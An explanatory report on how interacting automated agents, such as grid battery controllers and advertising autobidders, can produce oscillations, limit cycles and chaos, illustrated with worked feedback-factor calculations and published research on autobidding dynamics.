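# Feedback spirals among automated agents in advertising auctions and power grids

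## How agents that react to each other can lose stability

An automated agent is a program that observes a signal and acts on it without a person approving each action. Such programs place most of the bids for advertising space on the web. In electricity systems, they charge batteries, trade power, shift heating and cooling to cheaper hours, and disconnect equipment when voltage or frequency moves too far from its normal level. Each agent responds to a quantity that the other agents also affect, such as the price of an ad slot or the frequency of the grid, so every action changes what they all observe next.

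Most of the time this feedback is harmless, and the system stays near an equilibrium, a state in which no agent's rule calls for a change. Under some conditions, though, the reactions enlarge the disturbance that set them off, even when every agent works as its designer intended. James Clerk Maxwell analysed this problem in 1868 for the governors that regulated the speed of engines.

### From page load to payment

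When someone opens a web page with room for an ad, software on the page sends a request to an ad exchange, a marketplace for ad space. The request describes the slot and usually something about the visitor, such as their device and rough location. The exchange forwards the request to bidders, which have a fraction of a second to reply with a price. It picks the highest bid, sends the winning ad to the page and charges the advertiser. Each display of an ad to a person is called an impression. Search engines run their own auctions in much the same way, but the advertiser usually pays only if the person clicks.

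The auction's price rule determines what the winner pays. Suppose three advertisers bid $4, $3 and $2. In a second-price auction the $4 bidder wins and pays $3, the second-highest bid, whereas in a first-price auction the same bidder pays $4. Display advertising began with the second-price rule (Wong 2021, *Moving AdSense to a first-price auction*), and many selling platforms later switched to first-price. In 2019, Google's *Simplifying programmatic* announced the switch for Ad Manager, the company's marketplace for publishers' display and video space. The change did not affect auctions on Google Search and YouTube.

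The pricing rule changes how closely bidders have to watch each other. Under the second-price rule, a bid determines whether the advertiser wins, but not the price it pays. An advertiser that cares about value minus cost therefore does best to bid what the slot is worth to it, whatever anyone else does. Under the first-price rule, that advertiser would gain nothing by winning at full value, so it has to bid lower, by an amount that depends on what its rivals are likely to bid.

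Most advertisers now leave these bids to an autobidder, software that sets bids to meet a stated goal. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, describe the two usual constraints. With a budget constraint, the autobidder gets as many clicks as it can without spending more than a fixed sum. With a return-on-spend (RoS) constraint, the total value of what it wins must be at least a set multiple of the total it pays. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* gives the example of a shoe shop that wants $5 of sales for each $1 of advertising, a target of 500 percent. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) cites a 2020 estimate that autobidding accounted for more than 80 percent of online ad traffic.

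These constraints make each bidder's bids depend on the others' bids, even under the second-price rule. Suppose the shoe shop's autobidder wins 100 clicks at $1 each, and the clicks bring in $500 of sales, exactly on target. A rival then raises its bids. The shop now pays $1.25 for the same clicks, its return falls from 5 to 4, and its autobidder bids less. Because the shop's bids set the price the rival pays, the rival's clicks get cheaper, its return rises above its own target, and its autobidder can bid more. The two programs affect each other only through prices, so neither needs any information about the other.

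### Keeping a grid in balance

An electricity grid works under a harder constraint because generation has to match consumption from second to second. The wires store almost no energy, and batteries and reservoirs help only if something makes them charge or discharge at the right moment.

The quickest sign of a mismatch is frequency. Large generators on a shared grid spin in step and produce a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz) in Europe and Australia, 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the rotation of those machines. They slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. To a good approximation, for the first moments,

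rate of change of frequency = f₀ × ΔP / (2H),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the mismatch as a share of the running generators' capacity, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. With f₀ = 50, H = 5 and a sudden loss of 2 percent, the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz per second. Continental Europe starts disconnecting customers automatically at 49 hertz, so if nothing responded, that point would arrive in ten seconds. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and have no spinning mass of their own, so a grid that relies on them tends to have less of this cushion unless their electronics respond fast enough to make up for it.

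Grid operators pay for reserves, which are generators, batteries or large consumers that keep part of their capacity free to respond. The fastest reserves act automatically within seconds, in proportion to how far the frequency has moved. Slower ones take over during the following minutes and bring the frequency back to normal.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies more from place to place than frequency does. It can rise on a street full of rooftop solar panels at noon while it drops at the far end of a heavily loaded line. Equipment disconnects when voltage or frequency leaves a permitted band, and its ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance is called ride-through.

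Over minutes and hours, much of the balancing happens through prices. In Australia's national market and the main organised markets of the United States, the operator sets a new real-time price every five minutes. Roughly, it accepts offers from the cheapest upward until they cover expected demand, and the last offer it needs sets the price, which can differ from place to place when lines are full. A high price brings in more generation. It can also shift consumption to a cheaper interval, since car chargers and cold stores can wait. Shifting use in this way is called demand response, and it means that demand both helps set the price and reacts to it.

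### The feedback factor

Suppose a grid is short by 10 megawatts and several battery controllers measure the shortfall at the same moment. Each is set to supply only 30 percent of it. Three batteries would together supply 9 megawatts and leave a shortfall of 1, but ten would supply 30 and create a surplus of 20. In the next round, each of the ten absorbs 30 percent of that surplus. Together they absorb 60 megawatts, which leaves the grid 40 megawatts short.

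For N agents and a gap x, the rule is

x next = (1 − 0.3N) x.

The number in brackets is the feedback factor, by which a small deviation from balance is multiplied each round. The deviation dies out if the factor is between −1 and 1, and grows if it is outside that range. A negative factor means that the agents overshoot, so shortage and surplus alternate. If we write the total correction, 0.3N, as k, the factor is 1 − k, and the system is stable when k is between 0 and 2. Six of these batteries (k = 1.8) therefore settle after some overshooting, but with seven (k = 2.1) the deviations grow.

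Testing one battery would not reveal this fault, because a single controller multiplies the gap by 0.7 each round and brings it smoothly toward zero. The fault comes from too many controllers acting on the same reading. If the ten batteries took turns, each measuring the gap left by the one before, the gap after all ten had acted would be 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, of the original. The same ten batteries, with the same settings, can therefore stabilize or destabilize a grid, depending on whether they act at the same time.

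A one-round delay lowers the limit for stability from k = 2 to k = 1. Suppose each agent reacts to the gap as it stood one round earlier. The rule becomes x next = x − k × (x one round ago), and the solutions of z² − z + k = 0 determine whether the gap grows or shrinks. When k is above one quarter, both solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the gap swings back and forth, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k per round. The swings therefore grow when k is above 1.

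| Agents | Total correction k | Factor when reacting to the current gap | Growth per round when the reading is one round old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 1.34 |
| 7 | 2.1 | −1.1 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.73 |

Four agents with fresh readings remove nearly the whole gap in one round. If their readings are stale and the gap starts at 1 for two rounds, the gap over the next five rounds is −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91. The agents keep correcting after the gap has closed because their readings don't yet show the change.

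If the readings are two rounds old, the limit falls to about 0.62, which allows two such agents. For long delays, the limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds of delay. An agent that acts every minute on hour-old data is sixty rounds behind, and all such agents together can correct at most about 2.6 percent of the gap per round without losing stability. Acting more often helps only if the information also arrives sooner or each step gets smaller.

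Advertising has delays of this sort because a person may click today and buy next week. According to one Google guide, the bidder reacts immediately when an advertiser changes a target, but needs one or two conversion cycles to reach the new one (a conversion is a sale or other result that the advertiser counts). Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* adds that its algorithms give more weight to recent data and allow for the length of the cycle. Allowing for the cycle amounts to forecasting sales still to come, and a good forecast can remove much of the effect of delay. Neither guide gives the figures an outsider would need to calculate a feedback factor.

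The ten-battery example also ignores that real agents differ in size and timing, and that their responses are not strictly proportional. But near a balance point, most smooth systems behave approximately like the example, so engineers begin with the same calculation.

### Ways of failing

An oscillation is a repeated swing to either side of balance. It fades with a factor of −0.8 and grows with a factor of −2, but it cannot grow forever, because bids cannot fall below zero and power stations have a maximum output. Suppose such limits keep the gap between −5 and 5. Starting from a gap of 1, the ten agents then produce gaps of −2, 4, −5, 5, −5, 5 and so on. If a small disturbance changes the gap from 5 to 4.9, the next gap is still −5. A limit cycle is a repeating oscillation that a system returns to after a small disturbance, as it does here.

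Chaotic behavior also stays within bounds, but it never repeats, and tiny differences at the start grow exponentially even though nothing is random. If a difference of one part in a thousand doubles every round, after ten rounds it is as large as the quantity itself, and a forecast made at the start is worthless. The proportional rule above cannot produce chaos, which requires a rule that magnifies small differences and also folds large movements back toward the middle.

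Synchronization means that many agents act at the same moment because they share a signal, a rule or a model. If 100,000 water heaters of 3 kilowatts each switch on in the same minute because their timers have the same setting, they add 300 megawatts of demand. In a cascade, one failure or disconnection causes the next.

A spiral, in the strict sense, is a feedback process in which reactions enlarge the change that caused them. Only some of these failures qualify. A growing oscillation is a spiral, and so is a run in one direction with a factor above 1, as when falling prices lead programs to sell and their sales push prices lower. A fading oscillation is not a spiral. A limit cycle often begins as one and stops being one when it reaches its full width. Chaos enlarges the difference between two possible histories, which is different from enlarging the gap itself.

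The water heaters were not in a spiral either, because none of them reacted to another. Synchronization matters to spirals because it increases the total correction, as it did when the batteries acted together. Some cascades are spirals. When a generator disconnects because the frequency is low, the frequency falls further, which may cause the next generator to disconnect. A cascade is not a spiral when a power cut stops a pump and the idle pump then halts a factory, because neither stoppage makes the power cut worse.

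### Agents that learn, and "destabilising dynamics"

The batteries follow a fixed rule in which each corrects 30 percent. An engineer who knows the settings and the number of devices can therefore calculate the feedback factor in advance. A learning agent changes its own rule according to the results it gets. Autobidders are learning agents in a modest sense, since they keep adjusting how high they bid relative to their estimates of value. When agents can change the percentage they correct, a stable market can drift across the limit within months without anyone changing its settings. How fast it drifts depends partly on the learning rate, which is how far an agent moves its bid or rule in response to one round of results.

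*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction using dynamical systems, which are sets of equations that describe how quantities change over time. These quantities are the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings, plus the agents' strategies if the agents are adaptive. The paper calls the problems that can follow "destabilising dynamics", a broad term that covers feedback loops, cycles, chaos and sudden shifts in overall behaviour after a small external change. The seventh battery is a simple example of such a shift.

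Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) later used the term more narrowly in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, applying it to many agents that act in unison on the same signals and so disrupt the environment they share. In their hypothetical example, shopping agents all move to the seller with the lowest price. The rush leads that seller to charge more, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle starts again. This cycle combines synchronization with a feedback loop, and it doesn't require the agents to learn. The example isn't based on market data.

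Hammond and colleagues assert more than they measure, which is reasonable in a survey of risks but limits how much their claims count as evidence. Their discussion of destabilising dynamics includes no experiments of their own and relies on other researchers' results, the firmest of which are mathematical. One concerns Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and updates it after every try. A single Q-learner reliably finds the best policy under modest conditions, but several with partly conflicting goals can cycle without ever settling. Hammond and colleagues also cite work in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of learning agents rises.

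The survey offers much less evidence from working systems. It presents the 2010 flash crash as a feedback loop among trading algorithms, but notes later studies which concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash without causing it. It gives one reference for power grids, with no details. For recent AI models, it cites one small demonstration, in which two models placed in a loop gave stable or unstable outputs depending on the starting input. It reports no known case of chaos in the most advanced AI systems of early 2025, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary that accompanied the survey, says that most of the dynamics it covers "have not yet emerged".

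They argue that competition pushes firms toward agents that act faster than their human overseers, so systems with more fast-moving agents should be less stable. Speed does limit oversight, because a person cannot step in during a loop that finishes in seconds. But it does not necessarily make the loop itself less stable. In the battery example, stability depends on the total correction per round and the age of the readings, and a fast agent with fresh data and small steps can be the steadiest device on the grid.

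## How automated bidders adjust, and which ad markets never settle

When the shoe shop's return fell below target, its autobidder bid less. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) expressed this rule as an equation and studied where a market full of such bidders ends up. Their model leaves out most of the obvious sources of instability. Each autobidder has an exact value for what every ad slot is worth to its advertiser, these values never change, and bids move smoothly instead of in steps. Any instability must therefore come from the bidders' effect on one another's prices.

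### One multiplier per bidder

The model first divides each advertiser's values by its target. With the shop's target of 5, a click that brings in $5 of sales counts as worth $1. After this rescaling, the RoS constraint is that an advertiser's total payment must not exceed the total value of what it wins. The bidder's slack, U, is that total value minus the total payment. The autobidder tries to win as much value as it can while keeping U at zero or above.

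Paes Leme and colleagues illustrate the task with four items and a second-price auction:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the bidder | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Highest rival bid | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Price per unit of value | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

A bidder that bids its true values wins items 1 and 2, provided it wins the tie on item 2. It gets 8 of value and pays 7, leaving a slack of 1. If it bids 7/6 of its values instead, its bids rise to 3.5, 5.83, 8.17 and 7, and it also wins item 3. It now gets 15 of value and pays 15. Item 3 costs 1 more than it is worth, and the 1 saved on item 1 covers the loss. An advertiser interested in profit would never buy item 3, but buying it is the right choice for an autobidder with an RoS target.

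The 7/6 is the bid multiplier, m, and every bid equals m times the item's value. Under the second-price rule, the bidder wins the items whose price per unit of value is below m, so it buys the cheapest value available up to that cut-off. No other way of bidding does better when each item is a tiny part of the total, and this one still comes close to the best with larger items. The autobidder therefore only has to find the right m.

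As m rises toward 1, the bidder adds items that cost less than they are worth, so U grows. Above 1, each additional item costs more than it is worth and U falls. The best multiplier is the highest one at which U has not yet dropped below zero. An autobidder can look for it by raising m while there is slack and lowering m while the constraint is broken:

dm/dt = U(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ).

The slack depends on every bidder's multiplier because rivals' bids set the prices. Heating controllers and many commercial bidding systems work in a similar way.

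This rule meets the RoS target on average even if the bids never settle. Since m changes at a rate equal to the slack, the slack added up over a period equals the change in m over that period. The average slack from time 0 to time T is therefore

[m(T) − m(0)] / T.

If the multiplier stays between 1 and 3, the average is within 2/T of zero, which is 0.02 after 100 units of time and 0.002 after 1,000. An advertiser that checks its return once a month could find it on target each time, even if its bids swing up and down all day.

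An advertiser can meet its target and still win less than it could. For bidders that use a multiplier to stay within a budget, *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a low floor for the market as a whole. The total value that advertisers win, counting each advertiser's value only up to its budget, is at least half of the best achievable total, even if the bids never converge. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for bidders that also have return targets.

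### Two bidders settle, three may not

Take two advertisers and two items. Each advertiser values its preferred item at 2 and the other at 1. As long as each wins its preferred item, the price it pays is the other's multiplier times 1, so

dm₁/dt = 2 − m₂ and dm₂/dt = 2 − m₁.

Both rates are zero when both multipliers are 2. But suppose the first multiplier is 2.01 and the second is 1.99. The first bidder now has some slack and raises its bids, while the second is overpaying and lowers its own. Each move gives the other bidder more reason to continue, and the gap between the multipliers grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, per unit of time. It stops growing only when the multipliers approach 2 and 1. The first advertiser then wins both items, which are worth 3 to it, and pays 3, while the second wins nothing. When each advertiser had its preferred item, the two items were worth 4 in total.

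This is a spiral in the strict sense, even though it ends in an equilibrium. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that every two-bidder market of this kind reaches an equilibrium if the multipliers stay bounded and the values are spread smoothly enough that no single item matters much.

Their proof depends on having only two multipliers, which make the state of the market a point on a plane. Smooth paths on a plane cannot cross, so by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path that stays in a bounded region can approach only an equilibrium, a closed loop, or a set of equilibria joined by paths. The bidding rule excludes closed loops. Above a multiplier of 1, a bidder that raises its bids loses slack. When this holds for both bidders, any patch of starting points shrinks in area over time, but a loop would enclose a patch whose area never changes.

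With three bidders there is room for a loop. Paes Leme and colleagues arranged three advertisers and three items like a game of rock, paper, scissors:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each item has a strong bidder, which normally wins it, and a weak bidder, which sets the price. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, item 2 gets more expensive, and bidder 2 has to cut back. That makes item 3 cheaper, so bidder 3 can bid more, which raises the price of item 1 and forces bidder 1 to cut back. Bidder 1's decrease then travels round the ring in the same way, with each effect reversed.

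Near the balanced state, where all three multipliers are 2, these swings grow at a rate of 0.5 and take about 7.3 units of time per cycle. Each swing would be about 38 times as large as the one before, so the market soon reaches the point where items change hands and the simple equations no longer apply. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated what happens then, using a version in which values vary randomly around averages in the same two-to-one ratio to avoid complications from tied bids. Runs from three random starting points all ended in the same limit cycle.

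### Odd and even rings

The same design works for a ring of any length, in which each bidder sets the price the next one pays. In simulations, a ring of four bidders had two stable states, in both of which high and low multipliers alternated around the ring, while a ring of five oscillated without end. The researchers took the idea from the repressilator, an artificial gene circuit in which three genes suppress one another in a ring. Biologists had already found the same difference between odd and even rings in gene circuits.

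A short calculation explains the difference. Let x be a bidder's deviation from the balanced multiplier. Suppose its slack falls by a for each unit by which its own multiplier rises, and by b for each unit by which its predecessor's rises:

dxᵢ/dt = −a xᵢ − b xᵢ₋₁.

Small deviations die out if the growth rate in the table is negative, and grow if it is positive.

| Bidders in the ring | Growth rate of the fastest-growing deviation | If it is positive |
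|---|---|---|
| 2 | b − a | Two rival stable states |
| 3 | 0.50b − a | Oscillation |
| 4 | b − a | Two rival stable states |
| 5 | 0.81b − a | Oscillation |

In a ring with an even number of bidders, the bidders can alternate between high and low, and each one's position reinforces the next. With an odd number, they cannot alternate all the way round, because two neighbors would have to be both high or both low. This mismatch moves from pair to pair, and the bids rise and fall as it passes.

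The table also shows that a three-bidder ring oscillates only if a rival's bids affect a bidder's slack more than twice as strongly as the bidder's own bids do. Among rings with an odd number of bidders, this threshold falls as the ring gets longer, to about 1.24 times with five bidders.

The calculation assumes that only one rival affects each bidder, and only by raising the price the bidder pays. In a real auction, a rival's higher bid can also take away an item on which the bidder was losing money, which increases the bidder's slack. Paes Leme and colleagues found that this second effect was much smaller than the first in their rings.

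### What larger markets can imitate

In simulations, nine bidders in three linked rings produced quasi-periodic motion, which combines two regular rhythms whose lengths have no common multiple, so the pattern never repeats exactly. Small differences at the start stay small, so forecasts remain useful, unlike in chaos.

After their simulations, Paes Leme and colleagues proved a first theorem about linear systems, in which the rate of change of each quantity is a weighted sum of all the quantities. For any path of a linear system over a finite stretch of time, some market of autobidders can reproduce that path after rescaling. The basic component is an item worth 2 to one bidder and 1 to another. The first bidder wins it and pays the second's multiplier, so the first bidder's slack falls by exactly as much as the second's multiplier rises. Prices can only push a rival down, so where the linear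 system needs an upward push, the construction adds a mirror image of the variable that pushes down instead.

In the worked example, which has six bidders and 26 items, two of the multipliers trace a circle. The theorem guarantees that this path exists, but not that a market would stay on it. Four of the six bidders form an even ring with a = 0 and b = 1, so an alternating deviation grows at a rate of 1. If those four bidders' multipliers started 0.001 off the path, alternately above and below it, the deviation would reach about 0.5 within one lap, which is more than the circle's radius of 0.4. The three-bidder market's limit cycle is better evidence of lasting oscillation because nearby paths converge to it.

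The second theorem is about logic circuits, all of which can be built from NOR gates. A NOR gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 0. In the market version, a multiplier near 3 stands for 1 and a multiplier near 1.5 stands for 0. The output bidder competes for two items. It always wins the first at a profit, but the input bidders set the price. The second has a fixed price above its value. If all the inputs are low, the profit on the first item can cover the loss on the second, and the output bidder's multiplier rises until it wins both. If any input is high, the profit is too small to cover the loss, and the multiplier falls back to near 1.5.

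Paes Leme and colleagues can use this gate to turn any set of logical conditions into a market whose stable equilibria correspond exactly to the answers that satisfy every condition. When the conditions form a chain without loops, the bids reach the answer from almost any starting point. When the conditions contradict each other, as in "X is the opposite of Y, Y is the opposite of Z, and Z is the opposite of X", the market has no stable equilibrium and the bids cycle between high and low.

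A quick general test for stability is therefore unlikely to exist. Deciding whether a set of logical conditions has a consistent answer is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A fast method for deciding whether any given ad market has a stable equilibrium would also solve that problem. Proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't help much either, because bids may never reach it. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) cites the 2024 results for this point.

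### How the price rule changes the result

Everything so far assumes a second-price auction. Under the first-price rule, an item costs the winner m times its value, so a bidder's slack is

U = (1 − m) × value won.

Whether this is positive or negative depends only on the bidder's own multiplier. Rivals affect how much the bidder wins, and so how fast it adjusts, but not the direction. Every multiplier therefore moves toward 1, whatever the structure of the market, and Paes Leme and colleagues proved that they all converge to 1.

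A partial change to the payment rule can stop the cycling. Suppose the winner pays a share s of the second-highest bid plus a share 1 − s of its own. In the three-bidder ring with fixed values, a becomes 2(1 − s) and b becomes s, which gives a growth rate of 2.5s − 2. The oscillation dies out once s is below 0.8, which means the winner pays more than a fifth of its own bid. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated a larger market of two linked three-bidder rings, which settled when s fell below about 0.85.

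The first-price result depends on each autobidder using one multiplier for everything it bids on. A single multiplier is the best method in a second-price auction, but often not in a first-price one, where a bidder can gain by cutting its bids most where competition is weakest. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2024) note in *Autobidder's Dilemma* that first-price auctions give the best possible total value if autobidders keep to a single multiplier, and as little as half of it if they don't. Google's switch of Ad Manager to first-price auctions may have made that market more stable, but only to the extent that its bidders use a single multiplier.

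### Chaos without large steps

The most complex behavior Paes Leme and colleagues found was quasi-periodic motion. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with that earlier work, looks for chaos in the same equation, dm/dt = U(m). Chaos was already known to arise in learning systems that adjust in large steps. This equation describes continuous adjustment, so any chaos must come from the market itself.

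They didn't analyze an ad market directly. Instead they showed that one can imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit that has served as a standard example of chaos since the 1980s. Two voltages, x and y, and a current, z, describe its state:

C₁ dx/dt = G(y − x) − g(x)

C₂ dy/dt = G(x − y) + z

L dz/dt = −y − R₀z

The constants describe the electronic parts, and g is a curve made of three straight segments. The voltages and the current circle around one center for a while, then switch to another at moments that are practically impossible to forecast far ahead.

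The market can reproduce these equations only if one multiplier can push another up, as when a rise in y increases x in the first equation. The method that worked for linear systems fails here because it mixes the variables, and the curve g must depend on x alone.

Anagnostides and colleagues solved this with a negation gadget, an additional bidder whose multiplier, n, stays close to 3 − m, where m is the multiplier to copy. The original bidder and the additional one compete for an item worth λ to the first and 1.95λ to the second, where λ is a large number. The additional bidder always wins and pays λm. It also buys from a large family of items with different reserve prices, the minimum prices that the seller accepts, and the losses on these reduce its slack in proportion to n. The total comes to

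dn/dt = λ(3 − m − n).

If n is above 3 − m, it falls, and if it is below, it rises. When m moves, n catches up faster if λ is larger. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the error is at most of the order of (ln λ)/λ, so a large enough λ makes it arbitrarily small. Any upward push from m can now be replaced by a downward push from n.

A second family of items reproduces the curve. As a bidder's multiplier rises, it wins items with higher and higher reserve prices and loses money on each. Its slack falls more steeply where more items have similar reserve prices, so the designer can make the slack follow any falling curve by choosing how many items to place at each price. The curve in Chua's circuit doesn't fall everywhere, but the designer can make it do so by adding a term to it and subtracting the same term elsewhere in the equation.

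With these parts, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that autobidders can imitate Chua's circuit, and a wide class of similar systems, with rates of change that differ from the original's by less than any margin chosen in advance. This does not by itself prove that the market is chaotic, because small errors in the rates can add up to large differences in the path and sometimes change the kind of motion. The shadowing lemma rules this out for some systems, but Chua's circuit does not meet its conditions.

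For the last step, they simulated the market on a computer with λ = 100 and estimated its largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical runs move apart. They started two runs 0.00000001 apart, measured the distance every half unit of time, and each time moved the second run back to its original distance from the first. Over 2,000 units of time, with the first 200 discarded, the exponent was about 0.142. At that rate, a difference doubles every 4.9 units of time, and a difference of 0.00000001 grows to 0.1 in about 113 units. The model's unit of time has no defined length in a real market.

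Anagnostides and colleagues also checked a geometric condition that Zbigniew Galias had used in 1997 to prove chaos in Chua's circuit. The condition requires the flow to stretch two small regions and lay them across each other in a particular way, which forces the system to have infinitely many different cycles. Galias verified it with interval arithmetic, which keeps track of every rounding error. The market version also met the condition, but their check used ordinary simulation and needed a λ considerably larger than 100. The imitation theorem and chaos in Chua's circuit are both proved, but the evidence for chaos in the market itself is numerical. That evidence is strong because two different tests agree, although they apply to markets with different values of λ.

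### From constructed markets to real ones

All these markets are artificial. For λ = 100, each negation gadget needs an item worth 195 to one bidder and 100 to another, as well as a long series of items with finely graded reserve prices, a combination unlikely to arise by chance. The three-bidder ring is much more plausible because it needs only three advertisers who each have a strong market and set the price in a neighbor's. Limit cycles also tend to survive small changes in the values, so the ratios need not be exactly two to one.

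Real auctions usually have more than two serious bidders per item, which should help bidding settle. If one rival drops its bid but another sets nearly the same price, the winner pays about the same. That lowers b in the ring calculation without lowering a. Rings are most likely to matter in thin markets, where the same few advertisers meet repeatedly.

The model assumes that values are known perfectly and stay fixed, and it is harder to say how this affects the results. Real autobidders estimate the chance of a sale, and their estimates change by the hour. Random variation could hide a cycle, but it can also push a market away from an unstable equilibrium where it would otherwise have stayed. The model also omits the delay in sales data, which makes feedback less stable.

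Neither paper tests its results on auction data. All five researchers on the 2024 paper worked at Google, which has the data that would show whether multipliers cycle in practice. There is some older evidence that bids cycle. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues showed in *Dynamics of Bid Optimization in Online Advertisement Auctions* (2007) that bids can cycle when advertisers with limited budgets try to equalize their return on investment across keywords, and they noted that many working systems of the time had shown such cycling. To remedy this, they proposed adding small random disturbances to the auction. But their bidders followed a different rule from the one modeled here.

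### Bidders that maximize profit

Learning bidders have a better record of settling when they maximize profit. This is because, in a second-price auction, a profit-maximizing bidder looks for the multiplier at which U is highest, which is 1 whatever its rivals do. An autobidder with an RoS target raises its multiplier past 1 to the point where U falls to zero, and that point moves every time a rival changes its bids.

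The reverse is true in a first-price auction, where the zero point for an autobidder with a single multiplier is always 1 and the most profitable bid depends on the competition. A platform that changes its price rule to stabilize one kind of bidder's bids may therefore make conditions less predictable for the other.

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied profit-seeking programs that learn which bids would have done best in the past. In their second-price simulation, one advertiser valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. Individual bids kept varying, but their long-run distribution settled, as the theory predicted, though not on truthful bidding. The higher-value bidder always won and paid about 0.27 on average, well below the 0.5 it would have paid if both had bid truthfully. The lower-value bidder earned nothing whether it bid 0.1 or 0.5, so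 its past results did not favor bidding its full value.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if bids in a first-price auction converge, the stronger bidder wins and pays about the second-highest value. The bids did converge in their simulations, but not when they auctioned two ad slots at once under a first-price rule. Paes Leme and colleagues cite Kolumbus and Nisan's paper among the results that establish convergence in standard auctions, but it only partly supports that claim.

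Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2022), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games via Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging*, tested a much wider range of auctions, including ones in which bidders compete for bundles of items. Each simulated bidder has a strategy that sets its bid at each possible value, and it repeatedly adjusts the whole strategy in the direction that raises its expected profit. The strategies came very close to the known equilibrium wherever there was one to compare with, often within seconds. This evidence is experimental, because the mathematical conditions that would guarantee convergence do not hold throughout these auctions. This is also a method for computing equilibria, and it gives bidders much more information about the distribution of values than a live bidding program would have.

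Budgets make the contrast less clear. In *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, Balseiro and Gur (2019) studied advertisers that maximize profit within a budget and adjust their bids to how fast they are spending. They proved that the bids converge when everyone uses this method, and that in a large market no advertiser could gain much by switching to a different one. But a budget makes each bidder's best multiplier depend on prices again. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding an equilibrium among budget-limited bidders in second-price auctions is PPAD-complete, so no fast general method is known. A simple bidding rule that always reached equilibrium quickly would be such a method, so quick convergence probably requires favorable market conditions.

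Return targets don't rule out convergence either. The same paper cites Liu and Shen, who in 2023 found conditions under which autobidders reach an equilibrium by repeatedly choosing their best response to one another's bids.

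## How the speed of adjustment makes bids unstable, and what that costs

The equation dm/dt = U describes autobidders that adjust their bids continuously. Real autobidders check their results at intervals, change the multiplier once and hold it until the next check. Adjusting in steps can by itself keep a market from settling. Anagnostides and colleagues demonstrate this in a market with two advertisers and two items, which is small enough to work through by hand.

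### Bidding in rounds

This is the earlier two-bidder market, except that each advertiser values its preferred item at v, which can be any number above 1, instead of 2. If both start with the same multiplier, m, each pays m for its preferred item and has a slack of v − m. After every round, both bidders scale their multipliers up or down according to that slack:

m next = m exp(η(v − m)),

where η is the learning rate. When m equals v, the slack is zero and the bids stay where they are. Close to that point, each round multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the rule, which gives a feedback factor of

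1 − ηv.

The bids settle if ηv is below 2. For v = 2, that means a learning rate below 1. Here are the first eight rounds at three learning rates, starting from a multiplier of 1:

| Round | η = 0.9 | η = ln 3 (about 1.10) | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 3 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 3 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 3 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 1.86 | 1 | 3.34 |
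| 7 | 2.11 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 1 | 4.60 |

At an adjustment speed of 0.9, the factor is −0.8, so the bids overshoot by less each time and close in on 2. At ln 3, the multiplier alternates between 1 and 3. A multiplier of 1 leaves a slack of 1, which triples the multiplier, and a multiplier of 3 leaves a slack of −1, which divides it by three. This is a limit cycle, because a small disturbance shrinks to about 23 percent of its size every two rounds. At 1.5, the bids follow no visible pattern. A second run that starts at 1.001 instead of 1 reaches 1.51 in round 10, where the first run reaches 1.63, so the gap has grown about 120-fold.

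The limit depends on v as much as on η. In practice, slack adds up over all the auctions between two updates, so doubling the traffic has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. At η = 0.9, twice the traffic would change the feedback factor from −0.8 to −2.6.

### From two prices to chaos

When η passes 1, the overshoots stop fading. They cannot grow forever, because a very high multiplier causes a loss large enough to make the next multiplier collapse, as when it fell from 4.48 to 0.11. When η is just above 1, the bids alternate between two values. As η rises further, this two-step cycle becomes unstable in the same way the balance point did, with a deviation changing sign and growing on each pass through the cycle. The bids then repeat every four rounds, and at still higher values of η, every eight and then every sixteen.

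Mathematicians call this period doubling. For v = 2, the first three doublings come at learning rates of about 1, 1.26 and 1.33. The later ones come closer and closer together and end near 1.35, so raising the learning rate by about a third can take this market from steady bids to chaos. Above 1.35, the bids are irregular except in some narrow ranges where a regular cycle returns.

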